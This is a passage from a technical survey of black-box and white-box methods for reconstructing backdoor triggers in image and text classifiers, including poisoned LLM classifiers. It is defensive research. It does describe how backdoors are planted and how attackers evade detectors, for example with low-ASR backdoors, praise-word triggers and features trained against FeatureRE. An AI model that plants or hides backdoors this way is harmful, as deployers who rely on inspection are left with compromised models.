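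In the four-feature example, the decoy scores 0.40. Adding one trigger feature lowers the score to 0.35, adding a second leaves it there, and adding the third raises it to 0.97. An annealing search therefore needs to accept only one drop of 0.05 to escape the decoy. At a constant temperature of 0.05, it reaches the complete trigger after about 19 steps on average, compared with about 500 at 0.01.

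Annealing doesn't help on a plateau, where there are no drops to accept and the score still gives the search no direction.

### Smoothing the attack success rate

DeBackdoor deals with one kind of plateau by changing the score. For each input with the candidate trigger on it, let the margin δ be the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The smoothed ASR is the average over the batch of

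1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)).

The parameter λ controls the smoothing. When λ is very large, each input contributes almost exactly 0 or 1, and the result is the ordinary ASR. When λ is zero, every input contributes 0.5 regardless of the model's output.

Suppose a change to the patch raises the target class from 2% to 30% on one image, while the leading class falls from 90% to 60%. The ASR doesn't change, but the margin rises from −0.88 to −0.30. With λ = 5, the image's contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.18, an increase that a search can follow.

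Popovic and colleagues tested several values of λ and found that detection got much worse as λ grew and the score became more like the ordinary ASR. This is good evidence that smoothing helps. They report that the best value was 0.6.

A λ of 0.6 doesn't fit the rest of the paper. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the smoothed ASR could only range from about 35% to 65%. Yet the reported averages run from 10.2% to 99.9%, and the standard threshold for flagging a model is 95%. Even with a perfect margin of 1 on every image, reaching 99.9% would require a λ of about 6.9. Popovic and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9998 between the smoothed and ordinary ASR, but this doesn't explain the mismatch, because two quantities can correlate almost perfectly on different scales.

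The experiments may have used the model's raw outputs instead of probabilities. Raw outputs have no upper limit, and a margin of about 11.5 would give 99.9% with λ = 0.6. A customer who sees only probabilities could still calculate this margin, because the difference between two raw outputs equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In any case, someone who implements the printed formula with λ = 0.6 and a threshold of 95% will never flag a model.

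### Estimating a gradient over many triggers

B3D, the earlier black-box method by Dong and colleagues, takes a different approach. Instead of moving from one candidate to the next, it maintains a probability distribution over candidates and gradually shifts it towards those with a low loss. For every pixel, it stores the chance that the mask covers it (a Bernoulli distribution, or weighted coin toss) and a central value for its colour, around which it draws random variations (a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve). In symbols,

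m ~ Bernoulli(g(θₘ)) and p = g(θₚ + σz),

where z is random noise, σ is its size, set to 0.1, and g squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The search adjusts θₘ and θₚ to reduce the expected value of F, the Neural Cleanse loss with its penalty on mask size.

To estimate the gradient for the mask, B3D draws n = 50 masks, measures the loss of each one, and calculates

(1/n) · Σ F(mⱼ, g(θₚ)) · 2(mⱼ − g(θₘ)).

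Suppose a pixel has a 50% chance of being covered, and the loss is 2 when the mask covers it and 3 when it doesn't. Each draw that covers it contributes 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, and each draw that leaves it uncovered contributes 3 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3, so the gradient averages −0.5. Because the gradient is negative, a higher chance of covering the pixel lowers the expected loss, and B3D raises that chance. It then uses another 50 draws to estimate the gradient for the colours in a similar way.

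A search can get past a decoy by averaging over many candidates. Suppose each feature in the four-feature example starts with a 50% chance of being on. Averaged over all combinations of the other features, switching on the decoy raises the score by 0.196, and switching on any one trigger feature raises it by 0.186. A search that follows the gradient therefore increases all four chances together. Once the three trigger features are nearly certain to be on, the decoy lowers the average score and its chance starts to fall. The greedy search that started with every feature off did not reach this point because it measured only the effect of adding one feature to an empty pattern.

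But the starting point still matters. If each feature starts with a 10% chance, adding the decoy raises the average score by 0.280, while adding a trigger feature raises it by only 0.024, so following the plain gradient leads to the decoy. (B3D uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each coordinate, so its path could differ.) Once the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, nearly all the draws are the same, and the method has no mechanism for moving the search out of a local optimum.

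B3D also has the problem that Tao and colleagues identified in Neural Cleanse, where the mask multiplies the pattern, because B3D tests new colours through the current mask probabilities.

In its own tests, B3D did about as well as methods that use real gradients. Besides its 97.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it reached 100% on traffic signs and 96.0% on ten ImageNet classes, matching Neural Cleanse on both. A version that uses synthetic images instead of clean ones reached 97.5%, 100% and 95.5%, respectively.

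These figures count a backdoored model as correct even when B3D also flagged classes that had no planted trigger. B3D flagged the true target class alone in only 71 of the 129 backdoored traffic-sign models. Dong and colleagues suggest that poisoning one class may affect others, and they confirmed that one of their CIFAR-10 models had a second backdoor.

A lower loss didn't always mean better detection. For 3 × 3 triggers on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found smaller masks than B3D, with an average size of 2.3 compared with 3.5. But it wrongly flagged 8 of 50 clean models, while B3D flagged 2. Dong and colleagues attribute these false positives to the faint masks that Neural Cleanse allows, which can make a class look easy to reach even when they don't resemble a real patch.

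### Working with labels alone

AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, uses only labels and replaces the trigger problem with an easier one. Pasting a patch onto an image x gives (1 − m) · x + m · p, which is the same as x + μ − m · x if μ stands for m · p. When the mask covers few pixels, the last term is small, so adding μ to the image has nearly the same effect as pasting the patch. For each class t, AEVA therefore looks for a small μ that minimises

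ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + λ · |μ|.

AEVA uses clean images from class t to bring images from other classes close to the boundary of t. It then sends the model slightly altered copies of these boundary images, 200 for each gradient estimate, and uses the returned labels to work out which direction leads into t.

Guo and colleagues found that for a backdoored class, much of the resulting perturbation is often concentrated in a few pixels, which gives it a high peak. They prove a version of this for linear models and a simple kernel method, in the limit of unlimited poisoned examples, and their experiments support it for neural networks. The peak isn't a reliable sign of a backdoor on a single image. In one CIFAR-10 model, about 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than those for other classes. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak over several images. If the images were independent,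 the chance that all the peaks are low with six images would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%. Images tested on the same model may not be independent, so the real chance could be higher.

Across three image collections, AEVA correctly identified between 91.7% and 96.7% of the backdoored models and between 95.4% and 99.2% of the clean ones. It works best when triggers are small and there are few target classes. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was at least 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, but AEVA couldn't identify the target class when triggers were larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was at least 78.3% as long as fewer than three of the ten classes had backdoors.

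AEVA avoids much of the difficulty that local optima cause because it doesn't look for a complete trigger. Its peak should often lie inside the planted patch, so it might also be a useful starting point for a greedy pixel search that reconstructs the trigger.

### How DeBackdoor compares

Popovic and colleagues ran DeBackdoor for 10,000 steps with batches of 32 clean images. That takes about 320,000 queries per class if the search stores the score of its current trigger instead of remeasuring it at every step. On a single graphics processor, the search for a patch took about a minute per class for the larger models and 16 seconds for a small digit classifier. Through a service that answers 100 queries a second, it would take 53 minutes per class, or about 38 hours for the 43 classes of traffic signs.

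The main test used 2,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. The triggers were either patches or faint patterns blended over the whole picture, and the backdoored models had extra training to make them look statistically like clean ones. DeBackdoor scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on every group of models except digit classifiers with patch triggers, where it scored 0.9. It did better than AEVA, B3D and all 39 competition entries at detecting backdoors, naming the target class and reconstructing the trigger. The best competition entry trained a classifier on the parameters of 1,000 example models, which a customer with a single model couldn't do.

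WaNet warps the whole image using a small grid of numbers, and DeBackdoor searches over those numbers instead of pixels. There are 18 to 72 of them, depending on the grid. On models with one target class, the average smoothed ASR was at least 99.8% for backdoored models and at most 48.1% for clean ones. AEVA did little better than guessing, and B3D beat guessing only on handwritten digits. On LIRA, which adds different noise to each image, DeBackdoor again had a perfect AUROC, while AEVA and B3D did better than on WaNet but still had imperfect scores.

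These failures are consistent with the high accuracies that Dong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues reported, because both teams had tested mainly small patches with a single target class. Both methods flag a model when one class stands out from the rest. Often no class did in the 2022 challenge, because it included large patches and blended patterns, and a warp can't be written as a small patch at all.

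DeBackdoor can also handle attacks that send each class to a different target. It searches using images from one source class at a time, so it has to consider every pair of source and target. With ten classes, there are 90 pairs instead of 10 targets. Its AUROC was perfect here too, for both WaNet and LIRA.

Even when the AUROC is perfect, an inspector can misclassify models by setting the threshold badly. For LIRA attacks with several target classes on CIFAR-10, the backdoored models had an average smoothed ASR of 67.8%, so the standard threshold of 95% would miss at least some of them. Popovic and colleagues advise lowering the threshold when the search only approximates the attacker's trigger, but an inspector with one model and no clean ones for comparison may not know how far to lower it.

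DeBackdoor's results were also less even on another set of models, where the attacker wanted to change the label of only one source class. For traffic signs, it found every patch but only 76% of the blended triggers and 74% of the colour filters. For a backdoor that responded to rams in green meadows, it identified all the backdoored models without a false alarm, while the next best method found 62% of them.

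DeBackdoor's high-scoring triggers seldom matched the planted pattern. Popovic and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the textures of planted and reconstructed patches. It averaged 0.021 for CIFAR-10, 0.041 for CIFAR-100 and 0.034 for traffic signs, compared with 0.007 to 0.013 for random textures. Only the digit models had a high average, at 0.842. Yet the reconstructed patches usually had a higher ASR than the planted ones. One would expect this from a search that escapes local optima when the true trigger isn't the global optimum.

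An attacker can also lower the global optimum itself. Popovic and colleagues argue that a backdoor can't easily avoid having a trigger with a high ASR, which their method, DeBackdoor, relies on. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tested the method on backdoors with a deliberately reduced ASR. For LIRA, a high-ASR backdoor produced a clear peak at the target class, but reducing the ASR made DeBackdoor's scores much flatter across classes. For WaNet, several classes had raised scores even with the high-ASR backdoor, and the low-ASR one was even harder to pick out. A better search can't fix this, because there may be no high-scoring trigger to find. The drawback for the attacker is that the backdoor works less often.

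### Is annealing the reason?

AEVA and B3D are not greedy searches, although Popovic and colleagues say that both use hill climbing and fall into local optima that annealing avoids. Both methods estimate a gradient from random samples, and B3D changes the whole distribution it samples from at each step without checking whether the new one is better. They can still get stuck, since a gradient describes only the area around the current point, but their results don't show how a greedy search would have performed.

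The comparison also changes several things at once. DeBackdoor is given the trigger type, uses a different score from B3D and evaluates each class by that score instead of looking for an outlier. It also uses probabilities, while AEVA uses only labels. Any of these differences could explain why DeBackdoor did better. On WaNet, the choice of search space seems the most likely cause, because B3D and AEVA were searching for a type of trigger that WaNet doesn't use.

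Popovic and colleagues also credit the smoothed score, and say that AEVA and B3D optimise something closer to a less continuous score. That is a fair description of AEVA but not of B3D, whose cross-entropy loss already responds to small changes in probability.

DeBackdoor cites an experiment to show that annealing avoids local optima, but the experiment varies only the number of annealing steps. It shows how long the search needs to run. Neither the main text nor the appendix tests whether a greedy search would do worse with the same number of queries. That test would be easy to run, because setting the probability p to zero turns DeBackdoor into a first-improvement greedy search with the same templates, score and 10,000 candidates. To make the comparison fair, the greedy search should restart whenever it gets stuck and keep its best result. Without this comparison, the evidence supports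 DeBackdoor as a whole but does little to show that annealing helps.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Popovic and colleagues also argue from theory that annealing can reach the global optimum given enough iterations, while hill climbing can't. One of the two references they give is a paper on image segmentation, but such theorems do exist. They require the temperature to fall very slowly, and a short calculation shows why.

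Suppose leaving a local optimum requires a drop of d in the score. At step k, simulated annealing accepts that drop with probability e^(−d/Tₖ), where Tₖ is the temperature. If these probabilities add up to a finite number over all future steps, the search may stay at the optimum forever. If the temperature is c/ln k, each probability equals k^(−d/c), and the sum is infinite only when c is at least d. With c = d = 0.05, the temperature would take about 22,000 steps to fall to 0.005 and about 485 million to fall to 0.0025.

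DeBackdoor cools much faster. In a long run, its temperature falls roughly as ε/k, so the acceptance probabilities add up to only about ε/d. With ε = 100 and d = 0.05, the sum is about 2,000, so the search has plenty of chances to leave this particular optimum. Fast cooling can therefore work well in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Even a valid guarantee of eventually finding the global optimum would imply little about the result after 10,000 steps. A greedy search with unlimited random restarts will also find the optimum eventually, since one of the starts will land on it, and testing every pattern once is certain to find it in finite time. An inspector needs to know how good the result is after a few hundred thousand queries, which the theorems don't establish.

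### Changing several coordinates at once

A search can also escape a local optimum by making bigger changes. If two pixels help only when both are bright, a search that can change two pixels at once can find the improvement in one step.

The number of candidates that a search has to score rises quickly with the number of changes. The table gives this number for checking every possible change from one pattern, with eight alternatives per pixel and 30,000 tokens.

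| Coordinates changed at once | 32 × 32 image | Three token slots |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8,192 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 33.5 million | 2.7 billion |
| 3 | 91 billion | 27 trillion |

With 50 clean inputs, checking every pair of pixels once would take about 1.7 billion queries. For a three-token trigger, changing all three tokens at once is exhaustive search.

A search has far fewer candidates to test if it adds only the larger changes that make sense for the trigger, such as swapping two tokens or moving a whole patch. A three-token string has only three possible swaps. To shift a 3 × 3 patch one pixel to the left, a single-pixel search has to cover three new pixels, uncover three old ones and usually recolour the six in between. Most of the intermediate patterns may score worse than the original patch. DeBackdoor can move the patch in one step, which is another possible reason for its success.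 A greedy search could use the same move.

A search can also change many coordinates at random, but this becomes wasteful as the search gets closer to the trigger. If eight of a trigger's ten tokens are right, any change to three slots must replace at least one correct token. Large changes are therefore most useful early. B3D's changes shrink automatically as its probabilities approach 0 or 1.

The other drawback is that the loss doesn't show which of the changes helped. When B3D's mask probabilities are near 50%, two draws differ in about half the pixels. Suppose the loss is around 5 and covering one pixel would lower it by 0.1 on average. The true gradient for that pixel is −0.05, but with 50 draws the random error is about 5/√50, or 0.7, which is 14 times as large. Subtracting the average loss from every measurement would remove much of this error, though the published algorithm doesn't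 do so. Averaging over many steps also reduces it.

A greedy search would measure one pixel's effect directly and precisely by comparing two candidates on one batch. B3D's 50 draws give less precise information about each pixel, but they cover all 1,024 pixels at once. Which method works better depends on how strongly the pixels interact.

### Letting a language model propose triggers

For text, a language model can suggest a complete word, phrase or style at once. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do this for backdoored text classifiers. The method first trains a classifier on the poisoned data and selects the 5% of examples on which its confidence varied most during training. It takes the most common label among these as the target class. The language model then processes examples with that label and describes any pattern it finds. It adds the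 pattern to examples from other classes, receives the classifier's loss as feedback, and revises its instructions.

In one example, the trigger was "cf". The language model flagged the abbreviation in a film review that contained the odd phrase "a compelling yarn cf". Adding "cf" to another review was enough to change the classifier's answer. The whole exchange used 3,607 tokens.

This is very efficient, but the language model had already seen the trigger in the poisoned data, so we can learn little from the example about searching for an unknown one. In most of the tests, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training set, which makes the pattern easier to notice. A customer who can only query a finished model doesn't have the training data. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities to calculate the loss, but it also requires observing the classifier during training and retraining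 it afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the method removes backdoors but did not measure how often it recovers the exact trigger. They added the generated triggers to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the classifier. Over three datasets and four attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, a drop of 79.0 percentage points (the abstract gives 76.2%). The next best of the four other defences left an average ASR of 27.98%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. The worst case was a trigger based on sentence structure, where accuracy fell from 90.55% to 70.26%.

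The feedback seems to matter, since on one dataset the final ASR was 20 to 92 percentage points higher without the repeated revisions, depending on the attack. Two of the four attacks used a biblical writing style or a sentence structure as triggers instead of fixed words. No search over three token slots could represent these, but a language model can describe them and rewrite a whole text to match.

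A language model could search by repeatedly proposing phrases, given only the scores from a black-box classifier. It could jump between phrases that aren't connected by a series of one-word changes that each improve the score. But without poisoned examples, it would have to rely on prior assumptions about likely triggers, and for a film-review classifier its first suggestions might well be words of praise. Those would score well for the same reason that "blast" did. If the trigger were a rare token such as "cf", the scores wouldn't help the model find it until it happened to try that token.

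## Which changes to the score bring the search back to the true trigger?

When a decoy scores too well, the searcher can penalize every pattern that includes it. In the four-feature example, a penalty of 0.35 lowers the score of the decoy alone to 0.05, below the empty pattern's 0.10. A search that makes the best single change then reaches the true trigger from all 16 starts instead of 8. If the decoy originally scores 0.995, just above the true trigger, the same penalty lowers it to 0.645. The true trigger becomes the best pattern again, although a greedy search could still stop at the decoy.

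In practice, whoever runs the search doesn't know which features are decoys, so every penalty depends on an assumption about how planted triggers differ from other patterns. The penalty can make the search miss a trigger that doesn't fit that assumption.

### Small, smooth and connected patches

Neural Cleanse assumes only that the trigger is small. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at the false triggers that a basic search produced for two traffic-sign classifiers. Many were either very large or scattered across the image. A size penalty discourages the large ones but not the scattered ones, because nine pixels cost the same wherever they are. TABOR therefore adds a smoothness penalty, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

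s(m) = Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)².

If every mask value is 0 or 1, this is the length of the boundary between covered and uncovered pixels. For nine pixels away from the edge of the image, the penalties are:

| Arrangement | Size | Smoothness penalty | Separate regions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 × 3 block | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Straight line | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Nine scattered pixels | 9 | 36 | 9 |

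The smoothness penalty favours blocks over lines, though an attacker could use either. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) penalises only the number of separate regions, so a trigger in one piece can have any shape.

Counting regions is harder when mask values lie between 0 and 1. One method is to lower a threshold gradually from 1 to 0, keeping the pixels at or above it. In a row of three pixels with mask values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, one region appears at 0.9 and a second at 0.6, and they merge at 0.2, when the middle pixel is added. The second region lasts from 0.6 to 0.2, so it adds (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 to the penalty. The longest-lasting region, here the first, adds nothing. Gradient descent reduces the penalty by lowering the 0.6 and raising the 0.2 until the second region either disappears or joins the first.

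With this penalty, Hu and colleagues found a good trigger in about 30 iterations. Without it, they needed about 50 to find a reasonable one. A greedy search could also use the penalty, since counting regions requires no queries. For a mask of zeros and ones, the penalty is the number of regions minus one. It would give little guidance by itself, because removing a stray region of five pixels lowers the count only once its last pixel is gone. The size penalty guides the steps in between, since it falls with every pixel removed.

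Both penalties make an attacker's trigger harder to find if it is scattered. Nine separate pixels have three times the smoothness penalty of a block of the same size, so the search could choose a less effective block instead.

### Patches that hide the object

TABOR's other two terms use the model's output. In the notation of Neural Cleanse, with y for the correct class and t for the target, they are

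ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x)) and ℓ(t, f(m · p)).

For the first term, the search blacks out the area under the patch and checks whether the model still recognises the object. If a patch turns one traffic sign into another by covering its number, the model probably won't recognise the sign with that area blacked out, and the loss will be high. If the patch is a sticker in the corner, the model will still recognise the sign, and the loss will be low. For the second term, the search shows the model the trigger alone on a black background. A planted trigger should still produce the target class, and the term discourages extra pixels that don't contribute to that result.

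Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of images. They argue that real attackers prefer simple triggers and that a patch in the middle could hide something important from a human viewer. This is a reasonable guess about many attackers, but the restriction excludes any trigger that has to cover part of the object to work.

They tested TABOR on 20 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and 20 backdoored ImageNet classifiers, with either a plain square or a Firefox logo as the trigger. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies inside the planted one, and recall is the share of the planted mask that the search recovered. The averages over their published results are:

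| Models | Precision, Neural Cleanse | Precision, TABOR | Recall, Neural Cleanse | Recall, TABOR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic signs | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

TABOR mostly found pixels that belonged to the trigger, but it missed about half of the trigger on traffic signs and two thirds on ImageNet. A fragment may be enough to activate the backdoor, in which case the size penalty would favor leaving out the rest. Recovery also depended on the trigger's shape. On ImageNet, TABOR recovered 53% of a square trigger on average, but only 13% of a logo.

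The comparison doesn't show which of the four terms helped, because Guo and colleagues didn't remove them one at a time. TABOR also typically reported extra backdoors for classes the attacker hadn't targeted.

Guo and colleagues assume that the user sees only output probabilities, yet they optimise by gradient descent, which needs the model's weights. A greedy search could use the same terms without gradients. For each pixel, it would need 50 extra queries to test the blacked-out images and eight to test the trigger alone. A sweep of a 32 × 32 image with 50 clean inputs would then take about 469,000 queries instead of 409,600. The increase is small because the blacked-out images depend only on which pixels the mask covers, so the search can reuse those results for every colour.

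### Asking for several different triggers

A model can contain several triggers for one class, but a single search returns only one pattern. When Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for the same class, both TABOR and Neural Cleanse found only one. After they retrained the traffic-sign model to ignore that trigger, TABOR found the other, but the same procedure failed on ImageNet.

Hu and colleagues look for several triggers without retraining the model. They run the search three times, and each new run gets a reward for moving away from the triggers already found. With earlier masks mⱼ and patterns pⱼ, the added term is

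−Σ ‖m · p − mⱼ · pⱼ‖,

where the bars denote the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. Minimising it pushes the new trigger away from the old ones. This differs from a random restart, which may lead straight back to the same decoy.

The runs may still produce the same decoy in several places. If a white 3 × 3 patch moves one pixel to the left, six pixels change, and the distance is √6, or about 2.4 for a single colour channel. If it moves far enough not to overlap its old position, 18 pixels change, and the distance is √18, or about 4.2. When a decoy works anywhere in the image, the runs can therefore satisfy the distance term by moving it, without finding a new kind of trigger.

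Hu and colleagues' search only lowers the probability of the correct class, without specifying a target class. This avoids repeating the search for every possible target, but the label may flip to a class that has no backdoor. Having several candidates makes it more likely that one reaches the backdoor's target class.

On 1,008 models from the fourth round of TrojAI, the full method had an AUROC of 0.92. Without the topological term it fell to 0.89, and without the diversity term to 0.85. The 0.03 drop from removing the topological term is small compared with the variation between test folds, about 0.06 for the full method. However, the full method also did better than the version without it at each of the five smaller training sizes tested, so the topological term probably helps.

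The second difference is harder to interpret because when Hu and colleagues removed the diversity term, they also reduced the number of triggers from three to one. Three runs without the term might have done just as well. Their detector is a classifier trained on trigger features from hundreds of labelled models. With only 25 such models, its AUROC was 0.77, and a customer with a single model has no labelled models to train it on.

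### When the trigger changes the whole image

These terms help much less when the trigger isn't a patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) tested TABOR on four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. TABOR classified 93% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch, but only 55% when it was an image filter. It got 50%, no better than guessing, for WaNet's warping and for an attack that generates a different pattern for each image.

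Their own method, FeatureRE, drops the assumption about shape and looks at the model's internal activations instead. A trigger has to work whatever else is in the picture, so they expect its effect on the activations to be largely independent of the picture's content. FeatureRE has three parts:

1. It splits the network at the last convolutional layer, whose activations serve as features of the image.
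2. It looks for a small set of features, at most about 5%, and fixed values for them that produce the target class in any image.
3. It trains a second network to alter images slightly so that those features take nearly the same values every time.

FeatureRE flags the model if it assigns more than 80% of the altered images to the target class. Its accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for WaNet and 95% for the image-specific attack.

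A repair test gives some evidence that FeatureRE found features belonging to the true trigger. In the models with filter triggers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the features that FeatureRE had found. The attacker's own trigger then worked 0.29% of the time instead of 98.98%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. But the images that FeatureRE generates don't have to look like the attacker's, so the test is evidence more about how the backdoor works than about what the trigger looks like.

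An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can train the trigger features to depend on the rest of the image. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67% and the accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 87.36%.

Other researchers have also tried to separate the trigger's features from those of ordinary inputs. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bases trigger reconstruction on this separation. *Quarantine* (2022) separates them by deleting parts of the network. Trigger features survive this much better than ordinary ones, so one can find a smaller network that keeps almost all of the backdoor but performs no better than chance on clean images. The search for the trigger then runs on that smaller network. A black-box searcher can't use any of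 these methods, because they need access to the model's internals.

### Penalising words that are typical of the class

In text, the main decoys are words that naturally suggest the target class. Li and colleagues deal with them in *CSO-LLM* by adding a penalty to the margin, giving

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z),

where z is the candidate phrase and a lower score is better. M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target. C measures how closely the phrase's effect inside the model resembles a genuine move towards the target class. With φ for the activations at the last token in a chosen layer, it is

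C(z) = average of cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)).

The average runs over clean inputs x from other classes and clean inputs x′ from the target class. Each term compares the direction in which the activations change when z is added to x with the direction from x to x′. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, suppose the activations have only two dimensions, with a negative review at (0, 0) and a positive one at (1, 0). Adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (0.8, 0.2), almost directly towards the positive one (cosine 0.97). Adding the trigger instead moves it to (−0.1, 1), nearly at right angles to that direction (cosine −0.10). Both additions may change the model's answer to "positive", but only "magnificent" does so by making the review resemble a positive one.

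Li and colleagues observed such a difference in FLAN-T5-small, which they had poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously". Most of the cosines were clearly positive for the phrases with the best margins, while those for the planted phrase clustered slightly below zero.

By margin alone, the planted phrase ranked only 1,892nd among three-token phrases. The penalty changed the ranking of single tokens dramatically:

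| Token | M | C | Rank by M | Rank by J (λ = 50) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| blast | 0.472 | 0.267 | 8 | 786 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

These published figures contain a mistake. "MUST" has a lower M and a lower C than "infectious", so it should rank higher for any positive λ, but it ranks 170 places lower. The mistake doesn't necessarily affect "seriously", which has by far the lowest C of the tokens listed.

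With λ = 50, a difference of 0.04 in C outweighs the largest possible difference in M, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the penalty. Once the search has finished, Li and colleagues use the margin to decide whether to flag the model. For a model with two classes, they average the margins of the five best phrases and flag the model if the target class leads by more than 0.9. With more classes, they check whether one class's margin is unusually large.

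### How well the penalty works

Li and colleagues trained ten clean models for each combination of model and task, and ten poisoned ones for each attack. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative and to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into seven topics. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, while dirty-label attacks involve adding it to examples of other classes and relabeling them as the target class.

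The table shows how many tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" the search recovered, out of 30 across ten models at the higher poisoning rate. The first number in each pair is for clean-label attacks and the second for dirty-label attacks.

| Model and task | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 25, 30 | 5, 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 25, 30 | 5, 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 30, 29 | 5, 9 |
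| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 25, 30 | 1, 1 |
| FLAN-T5-large, topics | 27, 30 | 11, 15 |
| FLAN-T5-large, reviews | 28, 30 | 11, 0 |
| FLAN-T5-small, topics | 26, 29 | 5, 8 |
| FLAN-T5-small, reviews | 27, 30 | 1, 1 |

This is a good test of the penalty because the two searches differ only in whether they use it. The figures for Qwen3-4B are identical on both tasks, which suggests a copying mistake in one of the published tables. The other models show the same large improvement.

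The form of the penalty matters too. Li and colleagues tried a simpler version that compares the phrase's effect with the activations of target-class examples, rather than with the direction from the original input to those examples. In their tests of phrase recovery, it found at most 18 of the 30 tokens.

The penalty also improved backdoor detection. For Qwen3-4B on topics, the search with the penalty detected 38 of 40 backdoored models, identified the right target class for each, and flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, the search flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right class for a backdoored one.

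The evidence is narrow because the recovery tests used only two triggers, the single token "mb" and the phrase "Tell me seriously". A neutral phrase like this one suits the penalty well because it has little to do with either class. Li and colleagues also treat the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers, and leave free-form answers to future work.

The search is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes per model. A version that uses gradients to search over the numerical representations of tokens took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it doesn't return a phrase.

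The inspector must also choose λ and the layer. Li and colleagues fine-tune 20 copies of the suspect model, ten on clean data and ten with a known backdoor, and pick the settings that best distinguish the two groups. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the supposedly clean copies may still contain it. A setting that detects it could then appear to cause false alarms.

### A trigger made of praise

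An attacker can defeat the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with film reviews. The search still detected all ten backdoored models when the trigger was "magnificent", but neither it nor the faster version detected any when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent".

They reply that such an attack is no longer stealthy. They added 20 other words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", to negative reviews. These words had a median ASR of 42% and a maximum of 73% in the models with the "fabulous magnificent" trigger, and a median of 13% and a maximum of 34% in the models with "Tell me seriously". The backdoor had therefore spread to ordinary praise, which could make users suspicious. ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less predictable, removed both trigger words from the poisoned inputs, but accuracy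 on clean reviews fell by 4%.

This is a fair point about using the model safely, but it doesn't fix the search. An inspector who relied on the search alone would have approved all ten models. A filter also has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use, and ONION failed to detect "Tell me seriously". An attacker who doesn't know which defence the customer uses would have to guess, but a customer can reduce the risk by using both the search and a filter.

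### What a searcher could measure with queries alone

A searcher who can only query the model can compute M from output probabilities but cannot compute C, which requires activations, so they need another way to recognise words typical of the class.

The search can test each token on its own in the suspect model and exclude those strongly associated with the target, but this can also exclude the trigger. In the poisoned FLAN-T5-small, the trigger "seriously" by itself gave "positive" a probability of at least 98%, because the backdoor had changed the model's response to it.

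A clean reference model avoids this problem as long as it doesn't contain the same backdoor. Li and colleagues' earlier study, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, used the original FLAN-T5 from before fine-tuning. It excluded tokens that this model classified as "positive" with a probability above 0.8 or "negative" with a probability above 0.65, about 3,000 tokens for each class. This step uses only the model's outputs, and it kept every trigger word.

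The exclusion list also missed some decoys, including "blast" and several foreign words of praise. Lowering the threshold for counting a token as positive to 0.65 would have excluded more than 10,000 tokens, about a third of the vocabulary, perhaps including parts of the trigger. Li and colleagues always combined the list with a penalty based on activations, so their results don't show how well it works alone.

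Instead of excluding words completely, a searcher could subtract their effect in the reference model. Let E be the average rise in the target's probability when the candidate is added to clean inputs. The new score, with higher being better, would be

E(suspect) − λ · E(reference).

None of the studies discussed here tests this score, so we can only infer how well it would perform. Suppose "blast" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.60 in the suspect model and 0.50 in the reference, while "seriously" raises it by 0.15 and 0. With λ = 1, "seriously" scores higher, 0.15 to 0.10. If "blast" raised the probability by only 0.40 in the reference, "blast" would score higher, 0.20 to 0.15. With λ = 2, "seriously" scores higher in both cases.

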